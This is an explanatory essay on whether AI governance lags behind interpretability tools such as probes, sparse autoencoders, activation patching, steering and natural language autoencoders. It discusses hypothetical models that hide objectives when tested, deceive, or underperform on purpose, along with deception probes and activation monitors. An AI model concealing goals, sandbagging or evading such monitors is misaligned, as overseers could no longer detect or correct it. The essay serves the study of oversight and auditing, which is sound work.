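# Whether and why AI governance lags behind interpretability tools

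## What interpretability tools do and what AI governance consists of

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal computation produces its behaviour. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, audits and company rules that people use to try to keep AI systems safe and accountable. For the most part, machine-learning researchers build the interpretability tools, while legislators, standards committees, auditors and policy staff write and apply the rules. People disagree about whether the rules have failed to keep up with the tools, and much of the disagreement depends on what a given tool measures and what a given rule requires.

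### Why a model's code does not explain its behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that does arithmetic on lists of numbers in successive layers. The weights are billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every user and every question. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes an input, so they change from word to word. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record its activations, but a customer who types questions into a website sees neither the weights nor the activations.

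The program that runs all this arithmetic is short, and reading it reveals little. In ordinary software, a function exists because a programmer wrote it. By contrast, generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", writes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), crediting the phrase to his colleague Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. For example, researchers trained a small network to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) and found only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, a method from signal analysis that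 nobody had programmed into it.

Inspecting the activations of single neurons also reveals little, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. This would work because few concepts are active at once. Most of the tools below work with these directions.

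### Five tools

A **probe** is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher builds one by collecting activations from many texts, labeling each text for some concept (such as true or false, or polite or rude), and training the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. The trained probe then gives any new input a score for that concept. Probes are simple to build, but they can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. A high score also shows only a correlation, because the model may not use the information even though it is present in the activations.

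A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels in advance. It is a second, two-layer network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using as few nonzero numbers as possible. The nonzero entries are called features, and the output for a given input is a list of the active features and their strengths. A person or another AI model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music genres that express discontent. He also guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

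**Activation patching** tests for cause. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the model on both, then repeats the French run with a single internal value swapped for its counterpart from the Italian run. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries some of what separates the two cases. The usual score, which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out formally, is a difference:

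effect of component *k* = *F*(run with *k* swapped) − *F*(same run, nothing swapped)

Here *F* is any measure of the output, such as how far the model favours "Rome" over "Paris". Repeating the swap for each component shows which ones matter. This shows only the components that handle what differs between the prompts, so it misses those that register that the answer must be a city. A different choice of *F* can also change how the components rank.

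With **steering**, a researcher changes a model's behaviour by choosing a direction and a strength and adding that direction to the activations while the model runs. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can use steering to control a model and also to check whether a direction is labelled correctly, since adding a direction labelled as a bridge should make the model talk about bridges.

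The newest of the five is the **natural language autoencoder**. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced it. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the reasoning that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in it. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

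That objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers get readable text by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, warns that the explanations sometimes contain invented details and that staff look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements.

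One experiment with the new method combined reading and intervening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model would use in the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the text with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. In about half the attempts, the couplet changed accordingly, most often ending in "mouse" or "house".

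### How these differ from post-hoc explanations

"Explainable AI" has mostly meant post-hoc explanations, which account for a single output after the model has produced it. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of the input counted towards a decision. For a loan application, they might show that income pushed the result up and existing debt pushed it down. Sharkey and colleagues trace such methods to the question of why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the internal parts and steps behind a behaviour, started from the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems.

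Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, describe post-hoc methods as correlational and mechanistic ones as causal. They point out that a developer can manipulate SHAP so that it credits harmless factors for a decision that rests on a sensitive one. Their contrast is useful but too simple, because a probe reads a model's internals and is still correlational until somebody follows it with an intervention such as patching. The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer, is output and not a view of the internals, and research has found that it does not always match the computation behind the answer.

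A legal duty to "explain" an automated decision does not necessarily require an account of the model's internals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous AI systems fail, describes European explanation and transparency requirements as largely framed around systems and decisions. According to the survey, compliance for an AI agent that takes many steps will probably depend on records of inputs, tool use, approvals and outcomes.

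Black-box testing uses only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box testing uses its weights and activations, and grey-box testing lies in between. Whoever runs any of the five tools needs white-box access.

### The layers of governance

People who write about AI policy often speak of a governance stack, with broad duties at the top and detailed checks further down.

| Layer | Who writes or performs it | What force it has |
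|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, with regulators adding detail | Binding, with penalties |
| Code of practice | Experts, companies and other interested parties, usually under a regulator | Voluntary to sign; signatories can use it to help show that they comply with the law |
| Standard | Experts and national delegations in a recognised standards body | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
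| Technical specification | Standards bodies, industry consortia, government AI institutes | None by itself; it borrows force from whatever refers to it |
| Audit | Outside or in-house assessors | Depends on the law, customer or insurer that demands it |
| Company safety framework | The AI company | The company's own promise, except where a law gives it weight |

Standards, the middle of the stack, are its least familiar part. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found that companies have so far adopted few of the international ones. Law can give companies a reason to adopt standards.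 Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards to accompany the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirements.

A technical specification states exactly what a product must do or what test it must pass. Many products don't need a specification separate from the standard. Roberts and Ziosi note, for example, that a standard giving the dimensions and required performance of a shipping container is enough to build and test one. They argue that advanced AI does need separate specifications, because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write and the methods for testing models change faster than that. They propose that standards bodies describe the process and that quicker organisations supply the tests, such as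 MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes safety benchmarks.

Audits, tests and certification can provide what specialists call assurance, meaning evidence that a claim about a system is true. Sengupta and colleagues group audits with insurance and purchasing conditions as private forms of governance that can work without a regulator. One practical difficulty that came up in Roberts and Ziosi's interviews is that companies update their models so often that a certificate for a particular model may soon lose its value.

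Company safety frameworks are the fastest-changing form of AI governance and the least binding. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. The company judged the goal complete on 6 October 2026 and took it off the roadmap two weeks later. The same page archives goals that the company has modified. Publishing the changes lets outsiders follow them, but Anthropic still decides whether to make them.

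### One requirement, followed downwards

Suppose a law requires providers to show that their models do not deceive users. The law is binding, but nobody can yet use it to test a model. A code of practice might add that providers should assess deceptive behaviour before release, use up-to-date methods and record the results, which would tell a company when to act and what to file.

A standards committee would then have to define deception. If it defines deception as any output that leaves a user with a false belief, testers can look for it by comparing the model's answers with facts. If it defines deception as stating something that the model internally represents as false, testers can't identify it from outputs alone, because an honest mistake and a lie may be word for word the same. The committee would probably also require the company to choose a measure, set a threshold, keep records and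 have someone review them, but the company could meet all of these requirements with a weak test of its own choosing.

Whoever writes the technical specification therefore has to name the test. A black-box version would list the scenarios, the number of runs and the rule for counting an answer as deceptive. A white-box version built on a probe would need to specify the labelled examples for training it, the layer to read, the score that counts as a detection, the tolerable rate of false alarms, and fresh inputs for validating the probe. It would also have to distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, a problem Sharkey and colleagues describe. For example, a model summarising a spy novel might set off the probe without deceiving anyone. One remedy would be to then suppress the direction the probe reads and measure whether deceptive answers become rarer.

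With such a document, an auditor can rerun the test and compare the result with the threshold. Without it, the auditor can only confirm that the company has a procedure, followed it and kept records. The resulting certificate may be honest but give a customer little information about deception. The company's own framework is the only place where a named white-box test could be added immediately, because no committee has to agree, but the company could remove the test just as quickly.

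### The claim in dispute

The claim is that interpretability methods can already produce evidence about models' internal workings that would improve safety decisions, but that the people who write and apply laws, standards and audits neither require this evidence nor have arranged to use it. It also holds that they rely on documents and black-box tests instead. Calling this a lag implies that they should have acted by now, which someone could dispute while accepting the description. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that efforts to govern the most advanced models rarely specified any concrete use for an understanding of their mechanisms. They attributed the uncertainty about how technical progress would help governance largely to open technical problems in their own field.

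The lag of governance behind interpretability is often confused with the lag of interpretability behind model capability. Amodei's essay is about the second. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence and worried that very powerful systems would arrive before anyone could reliably diagnose them. He did not blame legislators for lagging behind the tools, and he opposed making internal examinations compulsory at that stage because he thought it was unclear what a law should ask companies to do.

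More recent evidence suggests that the need for interpretability tools is growing as models become more capable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a black-box monitor to read and makes monitoring activations more urgent. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, full mechanistic understanding of agents that carry out long tasks remains far off. Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly useful problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year.

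These facts complicate the charge that governance lags behind interpretability tools, because they make evidence from inside models more valuable but also give a regulator some reason to doubt that today's tools can supply it. More research would narrow the gap between tools and models, but only people who write rules and test methods can close the gap between governance and tools.

Views differ on whether AI governance lags behind interpretability tools. Sengupta and colleagues argue that it does, because audits and certification need causal evidence from inside models and mechanistic interpretability can provide it. Sceptics reply that the tools are not yet fit for use in regulation, so it is sensible for rules to leave them out. Others, including Lan and colleagues, argue that the problem is that the two fields lack shared measurements, guidelines and specifications that would let an outsider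 tell a sound interpretability result from an unsound one.

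## The argument that governance has fallen behind usable tools

Sengupta and colleagues made their case for building audits on interpretability in September 2025. Two of the three gave the argument a more careful form the following May: Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, contend that tests of outward behaviour cannot support some of the safety claims that governments now care about. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

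1. Tools that read a model's internals exist, and developers use them.
2. Oversight rests on documents and on tests of outward behaviour.
3. Outward behaviour can mislead, especially where a model does not write out its reasoning.
4. Institutions are therefore leaving useful evidence unused.

Developers do use the tools, though the clearest cases are narrow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. The Japanese company Rakuten runs an interpretability-based detector that stops customers' personal data from reaching outside suppliers, according to Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), an interview with two employees of the interpretability company Goodfire. The developers could not train the detector on real customer data, so they trained it on synthetic examples and had to make it work on real text in English and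 Japanese. Its results are easier to check than those of a detector of hidden objectives, because Rakuten can read the text and see whether it contains, for example, a phone number.

The evidence for the second premise is rougher. Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, codes and guidelines by the kind of evidence each accepts, which for 14 of them was behavioural tests, documents or both. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* gives an example from insurance, where companies accompany a pricing model with plots of how predicted risk varies with age or type of vehicle. If the plots look smooth and intuitive, executives and regulators tend to assume that the model behaves reasonably.

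Most of the weight falls on the claim that behaviour can mislead. Suppose that one model has a hidden objective and conceals it whenever it detects a test, while another model has no such objective. Both produce the same test record. An examiner who wants to know which model is on the table can write the problem as

odds after the test = odds before the test × *P*(record | hidden objective) / *P*(record | no hidden objective)

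Here the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the examiner has learned nothing. If a model concealed its objective imperfectly, it would leave some trace and the fraction would differ from 1. Amodei compares the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may produce informative answers but not ones anybody should rely on.

Internal signals can also disappear before they reach the output. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which probes detected an intention to refuse that dropped sharply just before the model answered. A tester who saw only the answer would not have known about the signal.

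Seth and Sankarapu object to behavioural tests only when they are used to show that something is absent from a model, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. They accept these tests for bias, for robustness and for showing that a model has some capability, because a tester can see the relevant behaviour directly.

### Interpretability as evidence for auditors and insurers

Sengupta and colleagues begin with the needs of auditors, certification bodies, insurers and corporate buyers, who must all judge models that others built. They propose designing models so that the evidence for these judgments is available from the start.

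The design includes "audit hooks", which would record the model's internal state as it runs, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. The hooks would also link each output to the circuits that produced it, which are groups of components that carry out a particular step. An auditor could then check, for example, whether the circuits that detect bias respond properly across demographic groups.

Provenance tracking would keep a history of the model's internal representations. Sengupta and colleagues expect it to satisfy documentation requirements under the EU's AI Act, but they do not specify whether the history should go back to the training data, to earlier layers or to earlier versions of the model. An auditor would need different records for each.

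Sengupta and colleagues also want transparency to depend on the reader's role, an idea they take from LoBOX, Herrera and Calderón's 2025 framework. For example, a regulator might see circuit-level records while a customer saw only a certificate. This would let a company protect trade secrets and still submit to inspection. Sengupta and colleagues do not list the roles or say who would settle disputes over access.

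With these parts in place, a certification body could repeat the same intervention tests on each new version of a model to keep its certificates current. An insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are and check for known patterns of deception. A buyer could require circuit-level traceability in the contract.

None of this exists yet. *Interpretability as Alignment* is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it relies on other people's research, much of it on small models or single components. It leaves prototype models with audit hooks, open-source audit software and trials with regulators to future work, starting with medium-sized open models.

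Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching does not yet scale to the most advanced models, that more than one mechanistic explanation may fit the same behaviour, and that sparse autoencoders can yield different features from one training run to the next. The last two are serious problems for an insurer, because two competent auditors might examine the same model and describe different mechanisms. Sengupta and colleagues also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model that do not hold up under scrutiny and give an auditor false confidence.

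The paper is also hard to cite as proof of lag because developers would have to impose most of the design during training, by making models more modular and sparse. Regulators could apply little of it to models already on the market. The design may also reduce performance. The paper states in one place that the constraints trade off against raw capacity, and in another that they may not sacrifice capability at all. It makes a better case that developers should build different models than that regulators have ignored a finished tool.

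### Governance built upward from concept detectors

An open-source project called HatCat tries to build governance on top of the detectors. Possum Hodgkin, who designs AI governance systems, developed it with the AI safety researcher Kaouthar El Bairi, and its code is in the public domain. Its basic component is a "lens", a probe for a single concept. The developers take the concepts from WordNet and SUMO, two large catalogues of concepts and how they relate, and have the model generate its own definition of each one.

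One component compares the lenses on the activations with similar lenses on the text. HatCat's *The little model under the hat* treats a large difference between the two as deception. But a large difference isn't enough to show deception, because a model writing a villain's dialogue or choosing tactful words for bad news could also represent something it does not write.

HatCat's *Fractal Transparency Web* sets out the full structure, in which each layer depends on those below it:

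| Layer | Function in the design |
|---|---|
| Substrate | The model that produces the activations |
| HAT | Reads the activations through lenses and steers the model where needed |
| MAP | Packages concepts and lenses so that different groups can share and translate them |
| BE | An agent that monitors and steers itself using the two layers below |
| HUSH | Safety limits, some imposed from outside and some that the agent adopts |
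| ASK | Contracts and treaties on who may read or change which parts of which system |

The idea is that a deceptive model would have to fool many observers with different lenses. The developers admit that this does not guarantee safety. If all the lenses read the same activations in much the same way, they may all miss the same things.

The project's boldest claim concerns European law. El Bairi and Hodgkin, in *Making AI Accountable*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, claim to have implemented 100% of the requirements of three articles of the AI Act. For Article 14, on human oversight, their system would alert a person when a model's reasoning and its output diverge, and let that person halt it. For Article 19, on automatic logs, it would record which safeguards were active and what they detected, and link the entries cryptographically so that any later change shows. For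 Article 72, on monitoring after a product is on sale, it would compare how often each concept is active now with how often it was active at the start, using the standard measure

*D* = Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)]

where *Q*(*c*) is concept *c*'s original share of activity and *P*(*c*) its current share. *D* is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two patterns move apart.

These are sensible engineering ideas, but none of them shows whether the lenses are right. A tamper-proof log can still contain false alarms, and *D* can rise because customers have started asking different questions, even if the model hasn't changed.

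The only validation that El Bairi and Hodgkin name is a 48-hour hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026, announced in *Hackathon sur la manipulation par l'IA*. They list six kinds of manipulation that the system can detect, including flattery and deliberate underperformance, but give no detection or false-alarm rates. HatCat's advertised figures are about 8,000 concepts, a delay under 25 milliseconds and 94% "suppression", again without error rates or a description of the test. With 8,000 lenses, a false-alarm rate of only 1% per lens would give a person overseeing the system about 80 false alarms at every reading.

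Access is another weak point. El Bairi and Hodgkin write that their approach makes a model's reasoning observable without the provider's cooperation. This is plausible for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and HatCat works only with those. When a reader asked about companies that do not control the underlying model, El Bairi passed on a suggestion from Hodgkin that the provider could train the probes and share only their signals, which the customer would keep testing against an accuracy threshold in the contract. That arrangement needs the provider's cooperation, but it is more realistic than the rest of the scheme because the weights never have to leave the company.

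### Rules that follow research

In April 2025 a lawyer working in AI governance made a related argument to safety researchers, that regulation can work only if it follows their research. The lawyer complained that the AI Act mostly requires developers to write technical documentation, and that it neither sets adequate technical benchmarks nor directs money to fields such as mechanistic interpretability. The lawyer had also seen regulators ask for proof that nobody will misuse a model, which researchers do not know how to provide. This last observation does not fit well with the claim that governance lags behind, because the regulators were asking for more than research can yet provide.

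*AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss* makes a similar argument about the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means in context, which differs from how most researchers use the words. The essay objects that NIST implies companies can reduce the risk with clearer communication and documentation, when the real obstacle is that a network's concepts are entangled and nobody fully knows how to separate them.

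It proposes matching each company's duties to how much control the company has over the model. Frontier developers would have to do interpretability research and share the findings. Large companies that adapt a model would have to explain their own version, and small ones that rent access would only have to be open about how they use it. The proposal is reasonable, but it would have governments require research. The paper even describes many models as inherently uninterpretable, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that usable tools already exist.

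### Holders with more standing, and their interests

Some of the people who make these arguments would profit if regulators accepted them. Lexsi Labs, formerly called AryaXAI Alignment Labs, belongs to the Aurionpro group, according to Muthoot Securities' *Lexsi Labs by Aurionpro launches Orion-MSP and TabTune* (2025). The group also sells AryaXAI, a platform for explaining and aligning AI in regulated industries, according to MoneyWorks4Me's *Aurionpro Solutions’ Arya.ai launches AryaXAI* (2024). A rule that required evidence from inside models would probably bring the group customers. The argument may still be sound, but buyers have good reason to want the product tested independently.

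Goodfire has more money at stake, having raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent.Space. The company describes treating models as black boxes as "an unnecessary handicap". In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, safety compliance is one of several uses for interpretability, alongside debugging and removing unwanted bias. Most of Goodfire's pitch is about better engineering and does not depend on what regulators do.

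Amodei, the developer with the most standing, supports only part of the argument. He agrees that outward behaviour is an unreliable guide to deceit, but in 2025 he preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release over requiring them to run the tests. He also said openly that his company, Anthropic, was investing in interpretability startups and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from the technology, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions.

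By June 2026, Dario Amodei wanted much stronger rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his call for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, and predicts that critics will accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The essay behind that report, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree who takes a whole day to say hello. It contrasts their slowness with the speed of AI, so it supports a broader complaint about slow government but is only weak evidence that governance has neglected usable tools.

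Two sources with less obvious commercial motives also put research first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges the US government to speed up interpretability research so that it can use AI in high-stakes settings with justified confidence. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, an academic group's submission to the US government, predicts that the companies that make AI understandable will dominate the industry. Academic labs have an interest in research funding, but neither document gives much support to the view that the tools are ready and only governance is behind.

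### From an existing tool to evidence a regulator can use

The list omits a premise needed to conclude that institutions are leaving useful evidence unused. Internal evidence must distinguish the honest model from the concealing one where behaviour does not, and someone other than the developer must be able to check how often it fails.

Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive responses with a 1% rate of false alarms. By the earlier formula, an alarm at those rates would multiply the odds of deception by 95, and no alarm would divide them by about 20, which would be excellent evidence. But the researchers measured the rates on scenarios where they already knew which responses were deceptive. A regulator would need the rates to hold for a different model with an objective that nobody had planted. If the probe's reading were equally likely whether or not the model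 had such an objective, the fraction would be 1 again and the examiner would learn nothing from the reading.

Seth and Sankarapu try to supply the missing premise by proposing a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, and support it with three pieces of evidence from the model's internals. A probe would have to detect the relevant prompts, scoring a randomly chosen relevant prompt above a randomly chosen irrelevant one at least 95% of the time. Activation patching would have to identify components whose removal makes the model refuse clearly less often. A comparison with the model before safety training would have to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

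An outside verifier would reproduce all three inside a secure computing environment to keep the weights hidden. The verifier would work within a fixed computing budget, apply minimum thresholds that the developer could not lower, and publish the result even if the reproduction failed. According to the paper, the simpler tests are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on models above 405 billion parameters is "aspirational".

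This is by far the most concrete proposal in this part of the debate, but its example is easier than the problem that motivates it. A tester can observe whether a model refuses a dangerous request without looking inside it. The argument for looking inside was that models might have hidden objectives, but the pilot excludes any claim that a verifier cannot decide on a set of test cases. If the pilot succeeded, it would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, which is worth knowing, but not that they can rule out a concealed goal.

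Seth and Sankarapu make a similar jump in reading California's SB-53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that a developer must therefore be able to establish the absence of hidden objectives, and they mark the law as unverifiable because no outsider can check this. They also acknowledge that a company can comply with SB-53 while the gap remains. To that extent, the gap is between what present methods can do and a requirement that Seth and Sankarapu have read into the statute.

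*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 conference paper, lists eight requirements for moving from having an interpretability tool to relying on it. Among other things, domain experts would define the safety property, technical auditors would find and validate the circuits responsible, and someone would check that any correction lasts and has no side effects. Current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot find circuits automatically at scale, and they cannot translate a finding faithfully into an expert's terms with an estimate of how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Without that estimate, a regulator who receives a correct account of one circuit cannot tell whether the dangerous behaviour runs through another.

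Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this. They call mechanistic interpretability "not yet mature enough" to close the gap on its own, and they would rather governments ask for narrower safety claims than accept internal evidence that outsiders cannot reproduce. In their version of the argument, institutions are late in arranging trials of the tools, but making a model's approval depend on the results would be premature.

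## Two rival diagnoses: the tools are not ready, or the measurement is missing

Some sceptics go further than Seth and Sankarapu. They doubt that studying a model's internals will ever give regulators what they need, so they see nothing wrong with rules that ignore interpretability. Others blame the lag on a lack of shared measurements, and think better research and more willing regulators will achieve little until those measurements exist.

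### Why a complex system may resist being taken apart

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather and the human mind. Meteorologists do not make forecasts by tracing every air molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Complex systems have a huge number of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections, so the effect of two components together is not the sum of their separate effects. Some behaviour appears only at scale. A researcher could therefore describe every component correctly and still be unable to predict what the whole system will do.

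The essay also makes an argument about length. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the weights. If that much compression were possible, according to the essay, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. An explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

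This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model, but it is weaker against asking a narrow question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents its own statement as false needs only a yes or a no, which doesn't require summarising a terabyte of weights. The point about unusual cases still applies, because a hidden objective could affect only one conversation in a million, and on Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the model it mapped.

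The essay also lists five methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, from feature visualisation in 2015 to sparse autoencoders, and calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". The list ends a year before natural language autoencoders appeared.

The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons rather than from single neurons or circuits. A researcher might record a model's activations while it answers honestly and while it answers dishonestly, find the direction that best separates the two, and then strengthen or suppress that direction. As evidence, the essay notes that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any one part. Its author, who has worked on representation engineering and so has a stake in the comparison, credits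 the approach with making models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge.

The alternative matters a great deal for governance because, like probes and steering, it works on a model's activations. A regulator who accepted everything in the essay would have good reason not to wait for circuit diagrams and some reason to consider activations. AI Frontiers proposes that developers set safety objectives and assess compliance directly in the model's representations. The essay is about where research money should go and does not discuss what a law should require. If it is right, Sengupta and colleagues' plan for circuit-level traceability is doubtful, but the probe test in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot could go ahead.

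### The gap between interpretability and the models

Amodei's April 2025 essay, written a month before the AI Frontiers commentary, was far more hopeful about mechanistic interpretability, but its forecasts also gave regulators a reason to hesitate. Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the models would arrive three to nine years before the tools that could reliably diagnose their problems.

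He suggested using export controls on chips to gain time. If democracies had a lead of one or two years over China, they could spend part of it improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems. By his own figures, that would not have closed the gap, but he thought even partial progress would help. Anthropic also set a nearer goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The practical evidence he offered at the time was modest. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

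If the tools trail the models by several years, as he forecasts, regulators will have to make decisions about powerful models before the tools are ready. The argument that the tools are immature therefore supports waiting to require internal evidence, but not waiting to regulate.

Sometimes the law already requires explanations that interpretability tools cannot yet provide. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where lenders must legally be able to explain their decisions and so cannot use models that nobody can explain.

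### What researchers thought governments could do with the tools

Sharkey and colleagues give the most detailed account of how interpretability might help governments, but it is mostly a list of things that might become possible. They illustrate the existing gap with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. In it, OpenAI promised to reduce the biological risks of its models but gave no details of the measures it might take. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use interpretability to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

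Several of their suggestions would help companies meet existing duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Evaluators who understood a model's internals could do this better, for example by drawing out capabilities it does not normally display, choosing more promising attacks to test, or checking whether it is underperforming on purpose. The Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents. A monitor that reads activations might detect an incident as it happens. Because developers can log all of a system's inputs and internal states, investigators could later work out which features of the input caused the incident, then use similar inputs to test whether a fix works.

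Other suggestions are further from current practice. Interpretability might help forecasters predict when models will gain dangerous capabilities, help people exercise their right under EU data protection law to have automated decisions explained, or help developers find and remove copyrighted works that a model has memorised. Governments could also use the tools to check whether companies obey domestic rules or whether other states keep to a treaty on AI, though Sharkey and colleagues call this more speculative.

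For evaluation and incident reporting, a company could offer internal evidence under the existing duty, so a legislature would not have to create a new one. The obstacle in these cases is the lack of a method that the regulator trusts.

Sharkey and colleagues also warn against claiming too much too soon. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulating AI, partly by claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call that claim false. People who say the tools are ready usually want stronger oversight, but a lobbyist can use the same claim to argue that oversight is unnecessary.

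### Measurement as the missing part

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) says that the barriers to governing AI are often at least partly technical, and uses the term "technical AI governance" for the analysis and tools that would help remove them. Jacob Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* turns this idea into a theory of how governance makes progress. Steinhardt works at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, so he is recommending the kind of work he does himself.

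According to Steinhardt, technology has repeatedly driven governance by letting people measure a problem and by making good behaviour cheaper. Measurement can help people decide what to do, as records of carbon dioxide did for climate policy. It can shift incentives by making bad behaviour visible to customers and the public. It can also make rules enforceable by giving inspectors a repeatable reading to compare with the limit.

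Steinhardt thinks AI governance lacks the measurements it needs. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardized protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art", and California's SB-53 has similar provisions. Without a shared set of tests, however, each developer largely decides how to measure its own models, and nobody can easily compare the results. Steinhardt does not blame reluctant politicians, because he believes voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI.

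Most of the measurements Steinhardt asks for concern behaviour, such as how often a model flatters or deceives its users. He discusses white-box analysis mainly as something outside auditors could do if secure technology protected the company's secrets. One reader replied that even with better behavioural scores, people could not trace or challenge a particular decision, because a model asked for its reasons simply produces more text. Steinhardt's theory can easily include measurements from inside models, but he does not argue that regulators need those most.

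The theory depends heavily on history, and two of his cases, methane and fuel economy, are well enough documented to check.

### Methane leaks: from detection to repair

Methane is invisible, and for a long time oil and gas companies could leak large amounts of it without outsiders noticing. It absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so satellites can detect a plume by measuring where those wavelengths are weaker in sunlight reflected from the ground. Steinhardt writes that satellites made it possible to trace leaks to particular operators, who now repair major leaks within days of detection. He also writes that this ability to measure leaks led the EU to require "satellite-verified standards" for imported fossil fuels.

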